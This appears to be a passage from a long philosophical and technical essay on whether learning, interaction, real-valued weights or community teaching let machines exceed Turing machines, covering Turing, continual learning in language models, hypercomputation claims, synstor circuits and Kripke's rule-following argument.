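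The 1950 paper supports Abramson's reading, because Turing's reply to the mathematical objection there doesn't mention learning, whereas his reply to Lovelace refers the reader ahead to the section on learning machines. There is support for Copeland and Piccinini in the lectures. In 1947 Turing discussed the limits of a fixed machine alongside the mathematician's search for new methods, and according to Copeland, learning is the crux of the reply in a lecture of about 1951. Turing probably did use learning against the objection but left this reply out of the 1950 paper. *The mathematical objection to artificial (machine) intelligence* (2025) also supports this view, arguing that the objection forced him to give up one of his core claims about machine intelligence, and that the machine he had in mind for the Turing test is "not a static machine but an enhanced machine".

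Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges believes that before the war Turing was open to the idea that intuition goes beyond what Turing machines can do, and that he dropped it around 1941, when he saw what mechanical methods could achieve against the Enigma cipher. Copeland says there is no textual evidence for such a change. Peter Hilton, who worked with Turing on Enigma, told Copeland that if Turing's thinking was changing so dramatically, "he concealed the fact very effectively".

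By Gödel's condition, each of the machines that Turing proposed to build is still a single machine with inputs. They were programs for digital computers, and any change to their instructions followed a procedure that somebody had written, acting on what the teacher and the random element supplied.

### Frozen models

The same analysis applies to current AI systems, most of which "remain static after deployment, even though the world keeps changing", according to *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). A chatbot whose weights don't change in use is one fixed machine until its company replaces them.

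Its context does change. If a user explains an invented word in her first message, the model can use it correctly in its tenth reply, because the explanation is still in the text it processes. It loses the word once that text is gone. Chatbots that remember things between conversations usually do so by saving notes as text and adding them to later contexts. These notes add to the tape but leave the table unchanged. They do weaken Edmonds and Gershenson's comparison of a compiled system, which no longer learns, with a person who can't form new memories, since such a person can keep a diary and consult it.

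Over several years, a product with one name may run on a series of models. Nobody has written a program that determines the series, since engineers choose the data and decide what to change. This resembles the process Turing described to Newman, in which choosing the next machine takes intuition and everything else is mechanical. Here the engineers supply the intuition, so whether one machine could reproduce the series depends partly on whether a machine could reproduce their choices.

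The reasons for freezing a model between releases are partly administrative. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that losing certification is a bigger obstacle to updating a released model than the computing time. After release, a model collects benchmark results, reviews by people who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests, and increasingly an external sign-off, all of which apply only to one exact set of stored numbers, the model's weights. For the people who certify models, the weights are therefore part of the machine, and a model with different weights is a different machine. *In-Cell Learning* looks for a way to let a model learn in use without changing the released file. Its argument has eight steps, and it says that one of them is still open.

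### Models that keep learning in use

Researchers have been working on several ways to let models change during use. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts a system as learning continually during use if it stores information from that use, in its parameters or in some other state, so that its later behaviour depends on it. In TTRL, one method in the survey, the model generates several outputs for a question without a known answer and is trained with a reward derived from those outputs.

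Other designs divide the model's numbers into fast weights, which change as the model processes a text, and slow parameters, which don't. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes how the two work together. If *S(t)* is the set of fast weights after *t* steps, *x(t)* the next piece of text, and *θ* the slow parameters, then in outline

*S(t + 1)* = *U(S(t), x(t), θ)*

The slow parameters, fixed by earlier training, determine how to construct each update *U* and how to use the result. The fast weights act as a memory for one text. This is Turing's division between permanent and temporary rules, except that training produced some of the permanent rules in these models.

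Some of these designs, including DeltaNet and RWKV-7, use forms of the delta rule. A version with two fast weights can be worked by hand. The answer to an input is the sum of the weights that the input switches on, and the rule divides any error equally among those weights. Both weights start at 0. If input 10 should give 5, the weights become (5, 0). If input 01 should then give 3, they become (5, 3), and the memory holds both pairs.

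*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance Seed and Peking University, adds fast weights to standard language models without retraining them from scratch. Each layer of a transformer contains a block that processes every position separately. The method uses the last weight matrix in that block as the fast weights and updates it one chunk of text at a time, with an objective tied to predicting the next token.

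All these update procedures are programs, so learning in use gives a model no power beyond that of Turing machines.

In practice, new learning damages old learning. Suppose the memory with two fast weights must also learn that input 11 should give 4. The weights (5, 3) give 8, which is 4 too much, so the rule subtracts 2 from each and leaves (3, 1). Input 11 now gives 4, but input 10 gives 3 instead of 5, and input 01 gives 1 instead of 3. No pair of weights gives the right answer for all three inputs. The same damage occurs in networks with billions of weights, even though they have far more room to fit all the answers.

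In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured how much learning new facts damages earlier ones in Qwen3-4B, a fairly small open model. They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained the model on twenty of them, one after another. They then asked it new questions about the first nineteen. Some tested recall of the fact itself, and others required using it, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

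When each fact came as the same statement in two fixed formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly at the end. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46%. Writing the fact on the tape, by putting it in the prompt, worked much better than changing the weights. The original model reached 91% that way, though the researchers graded that figure more leniently.

They also tested whether the damage depends on how the model learned the old fact or on how it learned the new ones. They trained the model on one fact, then on ten more, and then asked it about the first.

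| How the model learned the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% correct | 47.8% correct |
| Varied examples | 7.8% correct | 44.2% correct |

The outcome depended almost entirely on what came afterwards. An attempt to keep the updates from interfering with each other, by pushing them in separate directions among the weights, brought no clear improvement.

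After training on all twenty facts, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 of the cases taught by repeated statements. O'Neill and colleagues measured the probability the model still assigned to a plain statement of each of these facts. In the median case, 69% of the increase from the original training remained. So a model that has forgotten a fact, judged by its answers, still differs from the model that never learned it.

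## What interaction and continuous weights would add

None of the learning described so far lets a machine compute more than a Turing machine can. Theorists have proposed two ways to go further. One is to let the machine exchange messages with the world while it runs, instead of giving it all its input at the start. The other is to give a neural network weights with infinitely many digits, or weights that change in a way no program determines.

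People call the hoped-for result "hypercomputation" or "super-Turing computation". *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) uses both terms for computation that can do everything a Turing machine can and more, and attributes the extra power to interaction, evolution or infinity. In *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017) distinguish the terms, using "hypercomputation" for computing uncomputable functions and "super-Turing" for solving problems with exponentially fewer resources than a Turing machine needs. They warn that other writers use the terms inconsistently.

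### A machine that remembers between messages

A textbook Turing machine starts with its whole input on the tape, works through it and halts. *Paraconsistency of Interactive Computation* likens this to processing punch cards in the 1950s. In a conversation, by contrast, the machine's output can influence its later input.

The persistent Turing machine is a model of such exchanges. Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, calls it a minimal extension of the Turing machine and gives single-user databases and intelligent agents as examples. As *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* describes it, the machine performs an endless series of ordinary computations. Each one starts when the machine reads a message and ends when it produces a reply. A worktape keeps its contents from one computation to the next. If *i(t)* is message number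 *t* and *w(t)* is what the worktape holds when it arrives, a computable function *M* gives the reply *o(t)* and the new contents of the worktape:

(*o(t)*, *w(t + 1)*) = *M(i(t), w(t))*

If the worktape holds a network's weights, the same equation covers a network that learns from every message.

The computer scientist Peter Wegner started much of the debate about interaction. His 1997 article *Why Interaction Is More Powerful Than Algorithms* gives airline reservation systems as an example of behaviour that algorithms cannot express. A very small reservation system might sell two seats on one flight.

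| Turn | Message | Seats 1 and 2 before | Reply | Seats 1 and 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | book | free, free | seat 1 | taken, free |
| 2 | book | taken, free | seat 2 | taken, taken |
| 3 | book | taken, taken | full | taken, taken |
| 4 | cancel 1 | taken, taken | cancelled | free, taken |
| 5 | book | free, taken | seat 1 | taken, taken |

This machine's replies are a function of the whole conversation but not of the message alone, since "book" gets three different replies. An ordinary Turing machine can find the fifth reply by starting with the five messages on its tape and both seats free, applying *M* five times, and halting. The same method works for any finite conversation. *Computation Environments, An Interactive Semantics for Turing Machines* (2012) accordingly says that persistent machines extend computing to "computable nonfunctions over histories" and not to uncomputable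 functions over strings.

If the customer cancelled only because of an earlier reply, nobody could have put her message on the tape in advance. But *M* already determines a reply to anything she might send at any point. If she also follows a program, a single Turing machine can run both sides and work out each message from the replies so far.

A chatbot with frozen weights is a persistent machine whose worktape holds the conversation, so its replies can depend on earlier messages, just as the reservation system's output depends on the cancellation.

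### Whether interaction computes more

Wegner (1996), in *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction*, claims that interaction is more powerful than rule-based algorithms for solving problems. He makes the strongest version of the claim in *Models and Paradigms of Interaction*, where he adds "read" statements to a Turing machine and presents the result as a counterexample to the hypothesis that Turing machines capture the intuitive notion of computation. One of his examples is driving home from work, which an algorithm can't do without using information about the traffic.

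Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, object that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. They say interaction machines cannot compute any function that Turing machines can't. Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson argued in 2007 that none of the supposedly new models of computation, including interaction machines, goes beyond Turing machines. *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, describes all of Wegner's arguments as faulty in some respect but identifies a good idea underneath them.

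The critics are right that interaction adds no computational power. The reservation system computes nothing that a Turing machine couldn't compute from the same messages. An interactive machine can produce the answer to an uncomputable question if somebody sends it the answer. If a correspondent somehow knows whether program 70 halts on input 12 and tells the machine, the machine can store and repeat the message, as a notebook could, without computing the answer.

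Turing's oracle machines, which can consult a black box, already provide a theory of machines that get help. *Practical intractability* (2012), a critique of the hypercomputation movement, says that Wegner and his co-authors blur the difference between what a machine can compute alone (absolute computability) and what it could compute given the answers to some other set of questions (relative computability). The critique cites the logician Robert Soare, who thinks that oracle machines describe real online processes and that textbooks neglect them. An oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas customers change their minds. One can still treat the sequence of messages as the oracle, because a question such as "What arrived at turn 4?" has a fixed answer.

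Some writers have nevertheless argued that contact with an environment adds computing power. Ammon (2009), in *Beyond Turing Machines*, proves that no Turing machine can list all the computable functions on the whole numbers. Given any list *f₁*, *f₂*, *f₃*, … that a machine produces, the function *g(n)* = *fₙ(n)* + 1 is computable but differs from every function on the list. Ammon infers that systems in contact with their environment can escape any Turing machine defined in advance. But the proof shows only that each list omits a computable function. He introduces his new type of system by requiring that it can compute functions Turing machines can't, which gives no reason to think such a system exists.

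Collins (2001), in *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms*, uses interaction more modestly, against Roger Penrose's argument that no computer can match human insight. A researcher asks her employer questions as she works, and a program that imitated her would do the same. One could turn that program into a Turing machine with a single input by attaching an answering machine that plays the employer's recorded answers. Penrose's argument then requires asking the combined device to prove a theorem about itself. But recording the answers changes the device and therefore the theorem, so the program may ask different questions, to which the recorded answers don't apply.

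This is a difficulty for recordings, but it disappears if another program can work out the employer's answers as the questions arise, because the combined device then has the same code from the start. So the objection works against Penrose's argument only if no program could stand in for the people the artificial mathematician talks to.

Defenders of interaction have a better case when they say that the classical model describes open-ended systems badly. An airline's reservation system is meant to keep running, and the airline wants to know, for instance, whether any sequence of bookings and cancellations could leave two people holding the same seat. That question is about all possible interactions with the system rather than a final output. *When Turing Meets Milner* therefore supplements the notion of a computable function with that of an "executable process", a behaviour that a computer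 can exhibit while interacting. A conference paper, also called *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction*, proves that persistent machines correspond exactly to a very general class of transition systems, which describe a process by its states and the moves between them.

*Practical intractability* accepts that a model can express processes better than a Turing machine does, but denies that it can therefore compute more. That seems right about persistent machines. Even *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation*, which is sympathetic to super-Turing models, lists persistent machines among the models whose power it can't yet classify.

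### Advice

According to *Reactive Turing Machines* (2011), Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann claim more power for interactive machines, but only after adding what complexity theorists call advice. They hold that modelling the Internet requires advice because the Internet evolves without a uniform plan.

Advice is an extra input that may depend on the length of the original input but not on its content. For yes-or-no questions about strings of *n* binary digits, advice with 2 to the power *n* entries is always enough, because it can list every answer. Much shorter advice is sometimes enough. Broersma and colleagues note that one version of the halting problem is solvable in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. In this version, the input is a row of strokes that represents a number, so a row of 70 strokes might stand for the question of whether program 70 halts on input 1. There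 is only one row of each length, so the advice for that length can be a single digit, 1 if the program halts and 0 if it doesn't. The machine prints this digit without examining the program.

No program can produce the whole sequence of these digits, because it could then be used to decide, for every program, whether it halts on input 1, which is as hard as the general halting problem. The advice supplies everything that a Turing machine couldn't compute, and the definition leaves the source of the advice unspecified.

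In van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's model of the Internet, the advice represents the changes that people make to hardware and software over time. Nobody has a program that predicts those changes, but only finitely many have been made by any given date, so one long program could contain them all, with the dates they take effect. Only the infinite series of changes could be uncomputable. Even then, the system would solve the halting problem only if its engineers kept supplying correct answers to halting questions forever.

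### A weight with infinitely many digits

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a network of about a thousand units can simulate a universal machine. They also studied networks whose weights are real numbers. A real number can have infinitely many digits that follow no rule, so one weight can hold an infinite list of answers.

For example, let *w* be the number whose *n*th decimal digit is 1 if program *n* halts on input 1, and 0 if it doesn't. If programs 1, 3 and 4 halt and program 2 doesn't, *w* starts 0.1011. The network reads the digits with units that pass on their sum but output 0 if the sum is below 0 and 1 if it is above 1. Write *clip* for this operation. Starting with *r* = *w*, the network repeats two calculations:

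*d* = *clip*(20 × *r* − 1)

new *r* = *clip*(10 × *r* − *d*)

The first gives the next digit as the answer, and the second removes that digit and shifts the rest one place left. Here are the first four rounds, without the digits after the fourth.

| Program | *r* | 20 × *r* − 1 | Answer *d* | New *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1011 | 1.022 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.011 | −0.78 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
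| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To answer the question about program 70, the network runs 70 rounds and outputs the last *d*. If it had all the digits of *w*, it would be right about every program. A pocket calculator could do the arithmetic, and, as with advice, the network never examines the programs.

Siegelmann and Sontag showed that, in polynomial time, such networks solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time with advice of polynomial length. The digits of the weights serve as the advice.

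A program could not have produced *w* by training a network, because computable starting weights, examples and learning rules give computable weights at every step. A program that worked like the learner in Edmonds and Gershenson's proof could approach *w* by changing a 0 to 1 whenever the corresponding program halted, so *w* is computable in the limit. At any step, though, the network would give wrong answers about some programs.

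In a 2011 paper that Broersma and colleagues quote, Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann propose replacing infinitely precise weights with weights that change over time. Networks with fixed rational weights (fractions of whole numbers) are equivalent to Turing machines. Cabessa and Siegelmann prove that networks whose weights can change are as powerful as those with fixed real weights, even when every weight is rational at every moment. They suggest that evolution might therefore play a crucial role in what neural networks can compute.

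In the example, one could set the weight to 0.1 at the first step, 0.10 at the second, 0.101 at the third and 0.1011 at the fourth. Each is an ordinary fraction, but the endless series contains the same information as *w*. Broersma and colleagues point out that the network receives these changes directly, as a sequence of ever more precise numbers, rather than computing them or deriving them from feedback in a complex environment. This makes the changes an advice string. The theorem is correct, but the changes that give the network its power don't come from learning. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) cites several later papers on the same theme, some of which describe "plastic" or "evolving" networks as super-Turing. A network with a computable learning rule is just as plastic in the ordinary sense, but it has no such power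 unless uncomputable information reaches it in some other way.

Martin Davis argued against hypercomputation in general that if one allows uncomputable inputs, it is no surprise to get uncomputable outputs. His objection applies equally to the correspondent who knows about program 70, to van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's advice, and to a real-valued weight.

### What physics allows

A defender can reply that nobody has to compute the weight, because it might occur in nature. Almost every real number is uncomputable, as is almost every endless series of coin tosses. If a voltage or length is a real number, it probably contains information that no program could produce.

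According to Broersma and colleagues, Jack Copeland and others have argued that whether physical machines can compute more than Turing machines is an empirical question. Konstantine Arkoudas calls this a category mistake, because a process counts as computation only under an interpretation, which physics doesn't provide. Arkoudas has a point about interpretation, but it doesn't settle the matter, because if somebody found a box whose lights matched the answers to halting questions under a simple, fixed reading, people would still want to know how it worked.

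Physics gives stronger reasons for doubt. Broersma and colleagues say that the argument from real numbers rests on confusing a model with what it models. Ecologists describe a population of animals with a real-valued variable, though animals come in whole numbers. Engineers describe water as continuous, though it consists of particles. Both models stop working below a certain scale. Likewise, the digits of a voltage beyond some decimal place may exist only in the mathematical model.

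Even if those digits exist, someone has to read them. Broersma and colleagues report that Edwin Beggs and co-workers analysed a range of idealised experiments for measuring a quantity more and more precisely. In every one, the time needed grew exponentially with the number of binary digits, and they conjecture that the same is true for all reasonable physical theories. If the first digit takes one second and each further digit takes twice as long as the one before, the sixtieth takes about 18 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

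Noise becomes a problem much sooner. Each round in the digit-reading network multiplies *r*, and any error in it, by ten. An error of 0.00001 in the weight grows to 0.1 after four rounds, as large as the difference between the digits 0 and 1, so the network can't reliably answer for program 5. An answer about program 70 would require a weight accurate to about 70 decimal places.

Other proposed hypercomputers also depend on something infinite. A "Zeno machine" spends half a second on its first step, a quarter on its second, an eighth on its third, and so on. It completes infinitely many steps in one second, after which one can check whether it has halted. But its parts would have to move ever faster or shrink without end, which relativity and quantum mechanics rule out. Another scheme places a computer in a curved region of spacetime where it can run forever while an observer outside waits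 only a finite time. That computer would need unlimited memory and would have to keep working forever. Broersma and colleagues conclude that there is currently no evidence that anyone could build any of these machines.

An environment that sends messages avoids some of these problems, because each message can be short and clear. The environment would still have to contain uncomputable answers in a form the machine can use. Random input doesn't qualify, because coin tosses don't answer any particular question. The messages would also have to be correct, and the machine would need to know which question each one answered.

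It would also be hard to recognise such a source. To check its answers, we could run a program and wait for it to halt, or look for a proof that it never halts, but no method finds such a proof in every case. And any finite number of correct answers, like the record of human mathematics so far, could have come from a program.

### "Super-Turing" circuits

In 2025, two groups with several members in common published experiments on circuits that they call super-Turing. The basic component is a synaptic resistor, or synstor, a small electronic device named after the synapses between nerve cells. Its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through, serves as a weight. Lee, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *HfZrO-based synaptic resistor circuit for a Super-Turing intelligent system*, arranged 64 of them in a grid with eight input lines and eight output lines. Voltage pulses *x* on the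 input lines produce currents *I* on the output lines, and further pulses *z* on the output lines change the weights:

*I* = *W* × *x*

rate of change of each weight = *α* × *z* × *x*

In the first equation, *W* is the grid of weights. In the second, *α* sets the speed of learning, and *z* and *x* are the pulses on the two lines that meet at the synstor. If only the input line carries a pulse, current flows and the weight stays the same. If equal pulses arrive on both lines, the voltage acts on the layer of hafnium zirconium oxide that stores the weight, slightly raising or lowering the conductance.

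The circuit had to fly a simulated drone around obstacles to a target, in wind that changed at random and reached 17.5 metres per second. Fourteen people with no experience of the controls tried the same task with a keyboard. A small neural network on a desktop computer also flew the drone, stopping after about every 30 seconds of flight to update its weights for about 550 seconds. The circuit and the neural network both started with random weights.

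In *Super-Turing synaptic resistor circuits for intelligent morphing wing*, Deo, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a circuit of four synaptic resistors (synstors) to control a real wing in a wind tunnel. The circuit had to change the wing's shape to reduce the drag-to-lift ratio and keep it steady. In the harder test, the wing met the air at an angle of 18 degrees, which made it stall.

| Measurement | Synstor circuit | People | Neural network |
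|---|---|---|---|
| Drone: learning time in easy conditions | 4.4 s | 6.6 s | 127,568 s |
| Drone: reached the target despite trees and strong wind | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Drone: power | 158 nW | no estimate | 6.3 W |
| Wing at 8 degrees: learning time | 4.6 s | 16.8 s | 2,656 s |
| Wing at 18 degrees: learning time | 33.2 s | 55.8 s | over 34,000 s |
| Wing at 18 degrees: recovered from the stall | 100% | 20% | 0% |
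| Wing: power | 28 nW | no estimate | 5.0 W |

These differences are large, but they come from the learning methods as well as the hardware. The neural networks used a reinforcement learning method that updates the weights only after a trial ends, while the circuits adjusted theirs continuously by a much simpler rule. An ordinary computer could apply that rule to 64 numbers many times a second during a flight, and a comparison with such a program would show how much the synstors contribute. The power figure for the drone circuit excludes the interface electronics that connected it to the simulation.

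In these papers, "super-Turing" describes a system that changes its weights while using them. Lee and colleagues take the term from Siegelmann but say that the earlier theoretical models did not address learning and acting at the same time. Deo and colleagues say the circuit is in "super-Turing mode" while its weights are changing and in "Turing mode" once they have settled. By this definition, language models with fast weights would also qualify while they process a text, although they run on ordinary computers.

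Neither paper claims to compute an uncomputable function. The results also don't meet Broersma and colleagues' definition of "super-Turing", which concerns how the resources needed grow as problems get larger. Using tens of millions of times less power on one task of fixed size is an engineering achievement, but it doesn't measure that growth. Texas A&M (2025) presents the circuit mainly as a way to save energy. One of the researchers, who works there, says AI like ChatGPT is "awesome, but it's too expensive."

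The synstors' weights are far from infinitely precise. Lee and colleagues could set each one to any of 1,000 levels, or about 10 bits of information. The 64 weights together hold about 640 bits, as much as 80 characters of plain text. The levels also drift over time, and they became indistinguishable in devices kept at 85 °C. Lee and colleagues used standard circuit-simulation software to work out how a much larger grid of synstors would behave.

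## What being taught by a community contributes

The synstor circuit learned to fly its drone from its own errors, without using anyone else's experience of flying. Turing doubted that a learner could get far this way. In his 1948 report he wrote that an isolated man "does not develop any intellectual power". Sterrett explains in *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence* that he meant a man cut off from other people, not from the rest of the world. Such a man would still have plenty of experience to learn from, such as climbing trees and burning his fingers, but he would have to work out every technique himself.

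### The isolated man

Turing thought that a person has to spend about twenty years absorbing other people's techniques. After that he may do a little research of his own and make "a very few discoveries", which he passes on. Turing therefore regarded the search for new techniques as the work of the human community as a whole, and called it cultural search. He distinguished it from two other kinds. In intellectual search, a brain looks for a combination with particular properties, such as a program that solves a given problem. In evolutionary search, natural selection preserves combinations of genes that aid survival.

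Turing illustrated the point with a wolf that acquires a human cortex by mutation. The cortex would do the wolf little good, because nobody would organise it. But if the mutation spread through a small community of wolves that could already speak, as parrots do, they could pass information from one generation to the next, and the cortex might give them some advantage. He admitted this was all rather speculative.

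Sterrett finds that every method Turing considered for educating a machine involves people for much of the machine's development. Turing seems to have thought that one good teacher would be enough for a machine that carries out intellectual searches. Sterrett points out that even this machine would not develop in isolation from society, because its teacher developed within society.

That is true, but it also applies to programmers. Someone who writes a chess program by hand learned the game from other people, and may include openings that generations of players worked out. If one teacher is enough to connect a machine to society, then one programmer is too. The claim about community therefore holds only if teachers and programmers differ in what they can pass on to a machine.

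The evidence about people who grow up alone is poor. The best-known case is Victor, a boy found living wild in Aveyron, France, around 1800, who never learned to speak properly despite years of teaching. Nobody knows whether he had a disability before he was abandoned.

Machines make cleaner tests because their makers know what went into them. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play draughts better than he could. *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?* (Kodelja, 2019) describes two ways it learned. With rote learning, the program saved the positions it met along with their scores. It soon imitated the openings of master players but was always poor in the middle of a game. With a generalising procedure, it soon played a good middle game, but it never learned to play conventionally and its openings tended to be weak.

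A machine can learn a good deal without adopting the habits of expert players, though it may miss some of what they know. Draughts suits this kind of learning because the rules are fixed and the final position determines who has won. There are no such rules for judging whether a joke was tactless or an apology was good enough, and a learner can find that out only from other people.

### Social intelligence and long conversations

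Edmonds and Gershenson's case against designed machines starts from skills of this second kind. They list abilities that conversation draws on, such as working out the social situation, imagining what it is like to be somebody else, and reasoning in ways that others might accept. They explain these abilities with the social intelligence hypothesis.

On this hypothesis, which traces the advantage of human brains to life in groups, shared knowledge lets a group live in a place such as the tundra or the Kalahari, where a newcomer on his own would probably die. Groups that can adapt to many such places have an advantage in evolution. Social abilities are therefore primary, and skill at puzzles is a by-product. Playing chess brings no selective advantage, as Edmonds and Gershenson put it, but belonging to a society that invents chess and talks about it does. (An older idea from primatology, "Machiavellian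 intelligence", puts more weight on competition between individuals to form alliances.)

"Do Learning Machines Differ in Kind from Turing Machines?" argues that a machine would need a long period of acculturation to pass the Turing test, because a designer couldn't put in everything that people pick up as they grow into a culture. The argument concerns a long test, in which the tester can return to earlier topics. Suppose she mentions that her brother's wedding cake collapsed, and an hour later calls a failed job interview "another wedding cake". A good partner has to remember the cake and see that it has become a joke between the two of them, which no designer could have put in beforehand.

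This example supports less than it seems to. A designer can't supply the joke, but can write a procedure that stores earlier remarks and uses them later, as the airline's programmers did for bookings. The cake comes from the conversation, and the program only has to handle whatever comes up.

The general knowledge needed to see why a collapsed cake is funny is a better candidate. The difficulty here is the amount of knowledge required. Edmonds and Gershenson allow that one could compile an acculturated system into a Turing machine, so some finite table contains everything it has learned. In principle, somebody could have written that table without acculturation. Their argument makes it very implausible that anybody would manage this, but it doesn't establish their stronger conclusion that a purely designed machine will never pass the Turing test.

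The social intelligence hypothesis adds little to this, because it concerns why human brains evolved. It could be true even if a machine could get the same knowledge in another way. Feathers may have evolved to keep animals warm, but an engineer can't learn from that what an aircraft needs. And if the hypothesis were false and our brains had evolved for hunting, a conversational machine would still need to know about weddings.

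Language models test the argument in a way that Edmonds and Gershenson did not consider. The two researchers contrast designing a machine with a period of acculturation within a human society, and training on text is neither. Nobody entered the models' information about weddings by hand, so Edmonds and Gershenson were right that learning is important. But the models learned from a society's written record rather than by growing up in that society.

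Some of the abilities on their list depend much more than others on living among people. A model can get a large body of shared knowledge from text. But making friendships and alliances, which they say are maintained by frequent interaction, requires particular people and a memory of them. A frozen model can keep that memory only in its context or saved notes.

### Humans who calculate

Ludwig Wittgenstein offers a more philosophical argument for the importance of a community, which concerns what it is to follow a rule at all. According to Juliet Floyd, he first drafted some of his remarks on machines after holding a discussion group in Cambridge with Turing and their friend Alister Watson in the summer of 1937. She reads these remarks as a response to Turing's account of a mechanical step in his 1936 paper.

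Wittgenstein later wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate" (quoted in Lupacchini 2026, *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*). The remark makes more sense given that in 1936 a "computer" was a person employed by a government office or a company to do long calculations by following instructions. As Saha, Brooker and colleagues recount in *Thinking Like a Machine*, Turing broke that person's work into steps so small that none needed any thought, and then described a machine that takes the same steps.

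The philosopher Stuart Shanker, on whom Saha and colleagues draw, uses Wittgenstein to argue that Turing's comparison fails because our practices of calculation are not the same as a machine's operations. A clerk who gets a sum wrong can see her mistake, and she can appeal to the rule when a colleague challenges her. A machine goes from one state to the next, and nothing in this marks one result as correct and another as a mistake. However, Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, finds a radical anti-mechanistic strain in Wittgenstein's later work but thinks he was ultimately quite ambivalent about mechanistic explanations in psychology.

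Saul Kripke gave the argument its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using an example about addition. Suppose somebody has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a rule, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
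| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

When the person now works out 68 plus 57, she says 125 and insists that this answer fits what she always meant by "plus". A sceptic asks which fact about her makes that true, since she might have meant quus all along. She can't point to her past answers, because they all fit both plus and quus. If she says that she was following an instruction such as "count the two heaps together", the sceptic can give "count" a deviant meaning as well.

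A neural network raises the same question. A teacher could train it on all 3,249 pairs of numbers from 0 to 56 until it gave the correct sum for every pair. If it then gave 5 for 68 and 57, the teacher would call this a mistake, but the examples alone don't make it one, because the network's answers would still match all of them.

Kripke's problem differs from the earlier problem of the word "gleek", where several rules fitted the examples. That problem was about evidence, so more examples would help, but Kripke's remains even for somebody who knows everything about the device. An engineer who knows all the network's weights can work out that it will answer 5, but she can't tell from them that it should have answered 125.

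A handwritten table of rules doesn't help either. The adding machine with four rules computes plus. A table for quus would first count the strokes in each row and, if either has 57 or more, clear the tape and leave five strokes. The two tables differ, but we can't tell which rule a machine follows just by looking inside it. Suppose an adding machine has a worn part that makes it leave five strokes whenever a row is too long. We say that it adds and has a fault, though physically it now behaves like a quus machine in good order. To call the behaviour a fault, we need some idea of what the machine is supposed to do, and we can't get that from its present workings.

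### Where the standard comes from

On the community view, other people supply the standard that makes an answer right or wrong. A child learns "plus" from people who correct her when she goes wrong, and they count her as someone who adds once her answers agree with theirs often enough. Kripke's solution is along these lines. On her own, the child has only inclinations to give certain answers. She can make a mistake because she belongs to a practice in which other people also give answers and check hers.

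*Wittgenstein And Computationalism* gives a similar account of language. It discusses Jerry Fodor's idea of an innate language of thought that works like a computer program and that nobody has to learn. On the paper's reading of Wittgenstein, a language is a set of practices for social communication, so an innate language is a contradiction in terms.

Someone might argue that a system trained among people could follow their rules because it had taken part in their corrections, whereas a system programmed with its rules would only behave as if it followed them.

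But people hold programmed devices to communal standards too. Many small processors store a number in eight binary digits, which can represent values from 0 to 255. If such a processor adds 100 to 200, the result doesn't fit, so the processor stores 44, which is 300 minus 256. In a program that calculates wages, this is a serious error. In one that tracks an angle by dividing the circle into 256 parts, it is the right answer, because a full turn returns to the starting angle. The chip and its table of rules are the same in both cases, so whether it adds correctly depends on what people use it for.

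Saha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after trying to build a simple Turing machine from Turing's 1936 paper. They found that devising the instructions took a good deal of practical work, which Turing's paper almost entirely omits. Turing later said that setting up his planned computer for a new problem would be "virtually only a matter of paper work". They argue that this paper work is hidden in the finished machine, which then seems to do things on its own. In their view, machine computation rests on human activity "in every case, at all points", which would include adding machines as well as chatbots.

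A defender could reply that a programmed device still gets its standards from its designer's intentions, while a trained one gets them from the community. But Kripke's sceptic can ask what the designer meant by "plus" when she wrote the specification. If the community view is correct, the answer depends on the people who taught her to add. Both devices then get their standards from a community, though the programmed one gets them through its designer.

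Training on text isn't correction in the required sense either, because the learning rule compares a language model's output with what somebody wrote, not with what is correct. If somebody has written "68 + 57 = 126" on a web page, the rule treats 125 as the error and shifts the weights slightly towards 126, whereas a teacher would correct the page. The model usually gets sums like this right because most people who write them down do. Engineers can add later training in which a checker marks the answers, but they could use the same checker to test a program written by hand.

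Kripke's discussion of Robinson Crusoe also counts against tying the standard to a device's history. Kripke allows that Crusoe, alone on his island, can be said to follow rules, but holds that in saying so we take him into our community and apply our own criteria to him. We can do the same for a machine that nobody trained. The standard depends on whether people now treat the machine's answers as right or wrong, and they can do that whatever produced the answers.

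Critics of the community view point out that people sometimes discover mistakes in accepted calculations, which is hard to explain if agreement is what makes an answer correct. Defenders can reply that the community's practice includes ways of checking old results. Even if the view is true, it doesn't distinguish trained machines from programmed ones.

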